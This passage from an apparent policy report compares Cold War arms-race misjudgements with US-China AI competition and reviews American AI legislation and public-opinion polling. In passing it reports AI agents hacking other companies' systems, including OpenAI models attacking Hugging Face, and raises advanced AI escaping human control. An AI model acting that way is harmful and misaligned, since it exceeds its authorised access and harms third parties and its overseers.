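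The table shows how the figures for 1961 fell. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). All the figures are for launchers in mid-1961, except the main September estimate, which is for September itself.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
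| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs. The September estimate was higher, and the figure of four comes from the CIA's later analysis. The United States was ahead on either figure, because Ellsberg put its operational force at about forty ICBMs.

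Most of the error disappeared once the analysts had photographs. In September 1961 they forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

By September, though, the new president, John F. Kennedy, had already ordered more missiles. In January 1961 he told the Pentagon to speed up the entire missile programme, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reported. In March, Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, asked for:

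- 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19, with the full fleet at sea two years earlier than the old building rate would have allowed;
- twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile;
- about half of the bomber force on alert on the ground, ready to take off within 15 minutes.

Kennedy had reasons for these orders besides the missile gap. He told Congress that the United States had not led the world in missile strength, but added that deterrence did not depend on comparing the number of missiles on each side. He wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and submarines would have been useful for that however many missiles the Soviets had. He described the spare Minuteman capacity as insurance that might never be needed. The Air Force Historical Foundation records that in the same message he cut two squadrons of Titan missiles and reduced a new bomber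 to a research project.

Even so, the build-up continued after the gap had vanished. Under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, the United States had more than 850 land-based ICBMs and over 300 Polaris missiles, according to Time's *Defense*. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American rush to build missiles hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Kennedy's emphasis on submarines probably made the danger smaller than the same number of exposed missiles would have, because a force that can survive an attack does not have to be launched in a hurry.

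The Soviets did then build a large force. A declassified estimate on The Black Vault, a private archive site, puts it at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. American analysts had by then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that their forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. This looks like the spiral model, but it does not prove that American restraint would have stopped the Soviets. Analysts believed in 1961 that Moscow already wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would eventually build them.

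Several parties benefited from the belief in a missile gap. Khrushchev gained prestige from a force he did not have. The Air Force gave the highest estimates of the Soviet threat and stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme. President Eisenhower's political opponents used leaked figures to attack him. Few people with influence had much to gain from a low estimate, though this does not mean that the Air Force analysts were lying.

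### Soviet biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was any treaty. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. A British draft had included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union left both out of their joint text, according to the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies.

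At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its own offensive programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has undertaken. The journalist Judith Miller puts its peak workforce at 40,000 to 65,000, at more than 100 sites. It continued in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

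Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, found signs that some Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans had really stopped. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they describe how American intelligence operatives spread false stories about a secret US programme that had supposedly continued after 1969. Some of this material seems to have gone through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Soviet officials increased their production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. They are more cautious about the deception's role, saying it "may have" led to the massive expansion of the anthrax programme.

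If so, the United States made its honest promise harder to believe. In terms of the assurance game, it led the Soviets to think American restraint was less likely, even though the United States was in fact restraining itself.

Misunderstanding does not explain the whole affair, however. Soviet accusations about American biological weapons are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Leitenberg's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), points out that the Soviet Union had been making such accusations since 1949 and that all of them were fabrications. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so it did not begin as a response to American deception. Fear of American cheating would also have given the Soviet government good reason to want inspections, yet it agreed to a treaty without them.

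Some Soviet officials knew their government was lying. In May 1990, when the convention had been in force for 15 years, the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior figure in the programme, brought the draft reply to Victor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister. CISSM (2013) quotes Karpov's response: "I know that none of what is written here is true."

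Inspections could have shown Soviet leaders that the American programme had ended, and they would have made the Soviet one harder to hide. Without them, the United States had no easy way to prove that it was not cheating, and the Soviet Union could cheat for years.

### Using these cases to think about AI

Belfield and Ruhl argue that states should find out what a rival is doing before joining a race. They don't claim that racing is always a mistake, and they describe the Chinese Communist Party as a real threat. They worry that AI is especially easy to misjudge because software is harder to verify than older military technology. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible. Khrushchev misled rivals about his missiles in a similar way, but he had to hide an absence of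 launch sites from aircraft and satellites. A misleading AI demonstration would need much less concealment.

Some of their evidence about China is now out of date. In 2022 they dismissed talk of an "AI gap" by pointing to America's lead in chips, research and talent. The performance gap between American and Chinese models has since narrowed sharply, as Abiri's figures showed. A government could still follow their advice to check such claims, but it might find the results less reassuring today.

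The German comparison is weakest on capability, because Germany never had a serious bomb programme, whereas Chinese companies build and release advanced AI models that anyone can test. It remains uncertain whether China is racing towards superintelligence. The comparison is more useful on that question, because Compton inferred Germany's intentions from its scientific ability.

AI rivals are also less likely to get an answer as clear as the one satellites gave in 1961. A photograph can show a launch site and, often, a large data centre, but not what a company is training inside or how well it works. Biological weapons are a closer match in this respect, because a laboratory that could make them may also have peaceful uses. Whether inspectors could overcome this problem for AI is discussed later, in the section on verification.

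AI also differs from the earlier races in its commercial demand. No company would have built ICBMs to sell to the public, so governments could slow that race by ordering fewer. AI companies have customers and investors, so they would keep competing even if Washington and Beijing stopped fearing each other. Better intelligence about a rival might therefore remove an excuse for weak regulation without slowing development much.

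A mistake about a rival may also do more harm with AI, whether it leads a country to race or to hold back. The atomic bomb could not act against its makers on its own. If advanced AI could escape human control, a race against an imaginary rival might cause a catastrophe that no real rival had threatened. When the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but a country that kept to a limit on AI while its rival secretly built superintelligence might have no comparable deterrent.

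## The China argument in American AI law

Since 2017, fear of losing to China has been one of the most common arguments against AI rules in the United States. Opponents of these rules usually claim that China means to lead the world in AI and will not hold back, so a rule that binds only American companies would mostly help China. Politicians and companies have used the fear of losing to China to oppose privacy law, safety testing and state regulation, and to support military spending and limits on chip exports. Because the argument accompanies so many decisions, its presence alone does not show that it caused any of them. Better evidence includes the timing of a decision, its details and the other reasons officials gave for it.

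### How the argument reached Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The plan was good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to use AI to dominate other countries. It also did not show what China would do if the United States regulated AI.

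Much of this history comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim. All four criticize the race story and chose their examples to show how companies have used it. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the think tanks that influenced President Biden's China policy. The quotations and spending they collect are still useful, though they are better evidence of what companies argued than of what persuaded officials.

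Companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation well before AI safety became a political issue. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes, which Abiri cites, included a similar argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He may have been right about facial recognition, but the senators still had to judge whether keeping up was worth the loss of privacy.

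Others cited China when asking for money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, one official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Altman's own project stood to gain from the alarm he raised, as Arthur Compton's did when he warned of a German bomb.

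The argument gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission warned that Americans should worry about China's plans, resources and progress. It called for more federal research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. There is fairly good evidence that the commission influenced policy. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and equipment in October 2022, and Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, helped lay the groundwork. Concern about China also explains the policy's details, since its purpose was to slow Chinese developers.

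The commission's version of the argument therefore led to more government intervention, though the same fear later became a standard reason for less.

### California's veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

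Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a company was using a model for something risky or trivial. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that a state had no role in regulating a technology with implications for national security.

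A veto message may leave out some of a governor's reasons. Newsom did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had an obvious interest in keeping them. But that interest was in jobs and investment, which California could lose if a company moved to Texas.

Newsom's next decision is also hard to explain by a fear of China. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Since the veto of SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. If worry about China had decided that veto, Newsom would have had more reason to worry when he considered SB 53. Its lighter requirements better explain why he signed it. The China argument may have helped opponents of SB 1047 find allies, but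 there is little evidence that it decided the outcome.

### The repeal of Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, defended the repeal by pointing to DeepSeek's R1. He wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

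R1 cannot have caused the repeal, however. DeepSeek released it the same day, and Sacks posted his comment a week later. The Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, where it complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. A more general fear of China may have contributed, but the party had enough other reasons.

Sacks was also wrong to suggest that China had no comparable rules. As Abiri points out, China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including a requirement for security assessments before a company can release a model.

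In the same month, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and companies sent suggestions in March. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, even its request for looser copyright rules on training data. Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws that affect frontier models, meaning that a federal measure would override them. The first line of the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance. The plan recommends removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and discouraging state AI laws.

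The administration had chosen dominance as its goal before it asked the companies for their views, and several of them repeated its wording. So although the companies got much of what they wanted, their warnings about China may not have persuaded anyone.

Biden's senior advisers were at least as preoccupied with China as Trump's. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, found that every background conversation with Biden's advisers came back to China. Many of these advisers thought that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, so they tried to deny China the necessary chips while keeping watch on American developers. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. To them, winning means having most of the world use American chips and software, which gives them a reason to remove rules and sell as widely as possible.

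The Biden and Trump administrations both believed that China was a dangerous rival, so that belief cannot explain why one wrote the order and the other repealed it. They differed in their views of the technology and in their industry allies. Transformer links Biden's approach to Anthropic and to think tanks concerned with catastrophic risk, and Trump's to Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors.

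### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The table lists these attempts, drawing on reports that include two from Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Federal measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
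|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | A ten-year ban | The Senate removed it in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband funds for states with "onerous" laws | In force, but opponents dispute its legality |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | A proposal to Congress |
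| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | A three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI | Its sponsors split it into separate bills |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | A proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports | One of its sponsors is rewriting it |

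Supporters of the 2025 moratorium relied heavily on the argument that America had to compete with China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The House of Representatives passed the moratorium, but as a small part of a huge budget bill, so that vote is poor evidence that the argument had persuaded members. The argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, many Republicans who regard China as a threat wanted states to stay free to protect children and consumers. The two views are compatible, because the moratorium would have blocked nearly all state AI laws, including many that have no bearing on competition with China.

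Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, he presented a single national framework as necessary to keep pace with China. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and asked agencies to consider withholding grants from states whose laws conflicted with the goal of "AI dominance".

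The administration's political preferences and the cost of complying with many different state laws probably explain its choice of targets better than competition with China does. In the order, Trump singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems in matters such as hiring and lending. Such a law may be costly or badly written, but it has little effect on how fast a company can develop a frontier model. Sacks promised to leave state laws on child safety alone, although these can also burden AI companies.

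Conflicting state laws would be a problem even if China had no AI industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, points out that some state laws on online safety require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it. The association estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

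Colorado retreated in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing its AI law with one based mainly on giving people notice. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

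### The laws that passed anyway

Other states went ahead, and California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws for frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's within days of Trump's December order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA asked him to veto it.

Some defenders of state laws are Republicans. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said an executive order could not block states from acting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has proposed his own bill on safety plans and incident reports. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad pre-emption, even for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

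The China argument may still have affected what these laws contain. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and constant warnings about American competitiveness may have led legislators to settle for disclosure. The effect of these warnings is hard to separate from the effects of ordinary lobbying and honest doubt about which safety tests work.

In Congress, sponsors of new rules now use the argument too. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms:

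- Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check every six months that they were following them.
- The plans would cover catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes. These include cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action by a model.
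- A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The FRONTIER Act carries the safety provisions forward and applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte nevertheless presents the bill as a way to keep the United States the global leader in AI. He seems to think that limited rules for a few companies would do little harm to the American lead, and that one national standard might even help.

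Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which weakened the case for compromise on pre-emption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the FRONTIER Act would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that she wants new disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. In September Obernolte had hoped that a combined bill might be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 2 December Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Meanwhile, the same lawmakers were using the threat from China to argue for *tighter* rules on chip exports.

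### A voluntary accord and an opening for guardrails

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies' systems. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

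The belief that "whoever wins AI wins" is as much about the value of winning as about China. It raises the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, which can turn the assurance game described earlier into a prisoner's dilemma. But the Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes an administration that was reluctant to hinder hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, as well as wary of losing its lead. Both concerns favoured the same policy, so it is difficult to say how much either mattered.

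On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. Such an accord suits a president who worries about falling behind, because a company can drop a precaution that slows it down too much. That also means the accord offers little protection in a close race, when companies have the most reason to drop precautions.

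Trump sounded more flexible after his party lost the midterm elections. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he said that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also claimed, wrongly, that China had none. The election result is a more likely reason for his change of tone than a new view of Chinese intentions, since he was still making the same claims about China. He also still opposed international rules. On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

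Learning about China's AI rules might make Trump more willing to regulate, but perhaps not by much. Those rules largely concern AI services for the public and the content they produce, so they would not reassure an American president who feared a secret Chinese effort to build superintelligence.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of rushing.

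Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing to how quickly Chinese developers caught up in 2024. The gap mentioned earlier, which shrank from nine to two per cent, comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. On MATH, a test of mathematical problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in about a year. Chinese developers caught up even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that methods spread quickly through open models, published research and people who change jobs, while the cost of matching an earlier model keeps falling.

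These figures probably overstate how close the two countries were. When the best models get nearly every question on a test right, the gap between their scores shrinks, even if one would be much better at harder work. Measuring the lag in time partly avoids this problem. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

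More recent scores also show a clear American lead. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests. The best open models, which anyone can download, were all Chinese. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 44. The gap of about 12 points can't be compared directly with Abiri's percentages, and it leaves out any models that developers in either country haven't released.

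A seven-month lead is short, but the United States has stayed months ahead for more than three years. In that sense the lead has lasted, which counts against Abiri. The record also gives little support to the case for deregulation, because the United States was ahead both while Biden's order was in force and after Trump repealed it.

### Whether rules slow developers down

Abiri gives several examples of rules that did not hold an industry back. Companies that tested new financial products under a British regulator's supervision reached the market 40 per cent faster than usual, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave the regulator more resources.

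This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies that complete such tests may have been more promising to begin with and would have attracted investors anyway. The drug figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, so they cannot show that review is quicker than no review. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be very costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

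One of Abiri's Chinese examples also supports the other side. To show that China regulates its own industry, he notes that a security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, which is nearly as long as the average American lead. But most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to supply.

Some rules slow developers more than others. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents, as SB 53 requires, should take a large company little time, especially if it already has a plan. Waiting for a regulator's permission before training or using each new model could take much longer. Opponents who made the same claim about China against both kinds of rule ignored this difference.

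### Whether speed brings security

The best reply to Abiri is that even a lead of a few months may matter a great deal. A country with the best system for finding software flaws could repair its own networks and explore its rival's before the rival had anything as good. In AI research, an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a long one. Abiri concedes that giving up some safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

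Suppose, for illustration, that the complexity of cyberattacks that the best AI systems can handle doubles every four months. With a seven-month lead, the leader's systems could then handle attacks about 3.4 times as complex as the rival's could. A rule that delayed the leader by two weeks would reduce this ratio to about 3.1, and a six-month delay would reduce it to about 1.2. If this reply is right about the value of a few months' lead, that is a strong argument against slow licensing but a weak one against disclosure, audits or incident reports.

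Some rules could protect America's lead. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work, and a rival that stole a finished model could close the gap quickly. Stricter security requirements would make such a theft harder. Not all testing before release delays a model's use for national defence, since a government could let trusted defenders work with the model while the tests continued. Limits on a company's internal use of its models would, however, involve a trade-off, because companies use those models to help build better ones.

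Speed can also create the dangers it is meant to guard against. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, so this threat came from the country in the lead. Abiri expects the same pattern with biological weapons, where a powerful model without safeguards could help small groups do what once required a state laboratory. Being ahead of China would not prevent either harm, though better American models might help with defence.

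In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, a scholar of international relations and technology goes further, arguing that slowing American development would slow China's too. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models and research, since copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. But it probably holds only while they are behind. As they caught up, they would depend less on American discoveries, and an American pause would be more likely to let them overtake.

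## Whether American voters accept the China argument

American politicians and companies have warned for years that regulating AI in the United States would help China. An ordinary poll can show whether voters agree. An experiment can also show whether a message changes people's minds, because researchers randomly choose who reads it.

### Experiments on rivalry and weapons

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early test in 2019, as part of a survey of Americans for the research group GovAI. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every respondent first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

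- a nationalist article in favour of heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official;
- an article on the risk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- an article on the same risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should "invest more in AI military capabilities" so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

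On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their views on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who favoured one were hardly more likely to oppose the other.

Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way. The Hawking article also had little effect, although it contained much the same warning about war. The Musk article's effect may therefore have come from its wording or speaker as much as from the danger it described.

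Research on autonomous weapons has found that a rival's behaviour can have a larger effect. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons, as she recalls in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz tested whether this opposition would hold once people had a reason to want the weapons. Support rose when respondents read that the weapons were more effective than others or would protect American troops. Horowitz says in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that when people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, their moral qualms went away "all of a sudden".

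Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only scenarios favourable to the weapons. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, accepting that he had used a convenience sample and had not tested a case in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives. Carpenter did not dispute his claim that opinion depends on context, but she objected in a comment on the reply that his questions had made people think only about short-term military necessity and set their consciences aside.

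Both experiments took place when few Americans had any experience of advanced AI, but newer work supports Horowitz's main finding. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals *or allies* were developing them. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the effect of allies. Perhaps the weapons seem more normal once other countries have them. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, which fits Zhang and Dafoe's near-zero correlation. Someone who wants to match a rival's weapons may still prefer that neither side had them, as a player in an assurance game would.

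The type of enemy seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using the weapons did not differ significantly whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup poll from spring 2025 in which 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people, who may have taken the second as a hint to reconsider. Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), names China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general.

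Attitudes to AI may matter more than attitudes to rivals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, possibly because they thought going without it would be too dangerous for their country. These are correlations, so they do not show what would change people's views.

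None of these experiments measured attitudes toward safety rules for AI companies. A person could want the army to match China's weapons and still want strict rules for chatbots. Evidence on attitudes toward such rules comes mainly from polls.

### Polls on leadership and polls on rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though many do not feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important.

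The research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent chose 6 or higher and 37 per cent chose 10. These results may be closer to Pew's than RAND's more emphatic headline suggests. If a 6 is roughly "somewhat important", RAND's 72 per cent is close to the 77 per cent in Pew's top two groups combined.

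RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, and again 72 per cent answered 6 or higher. People who knew more about AI valued American leadership more, but they were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that this worry comes from general views of China rather than fears about AI.

Pollsters get a different answer when they make people choose between safety and speed. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. His polling company, Change Research, had found similar views a year earlier in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025). Even larger majorities favored caution in polls by Gallup, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and by Fox News, reported in Balara's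 *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

| Poll | Date and sample | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | 23–28 March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increases AI risk | 62% to 20% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 25 April–5 May 2025, 3,128 adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
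| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Less strict rules, to protect the lead | A majority for stricter rules |

### Why the answers differ

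Respondents asked about importance don't have to choose between safety and leadership, because they can call both important. In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 per cent must have held both views, though a politician could accurately quote either figure and leave out the other.

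The wording of a forced choice also matters. Few people would object to rules that make AI "safe and fair", and many would hesitate to choose an option that "increases AI risk". Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules without naming any, but the arguments in Congress and the states are mostly about new ones. The questions are also worded as if rules would slow developers down. A voter who chooses strict rules might be willing to lose the lead, or might doubt that the rules would cause that.

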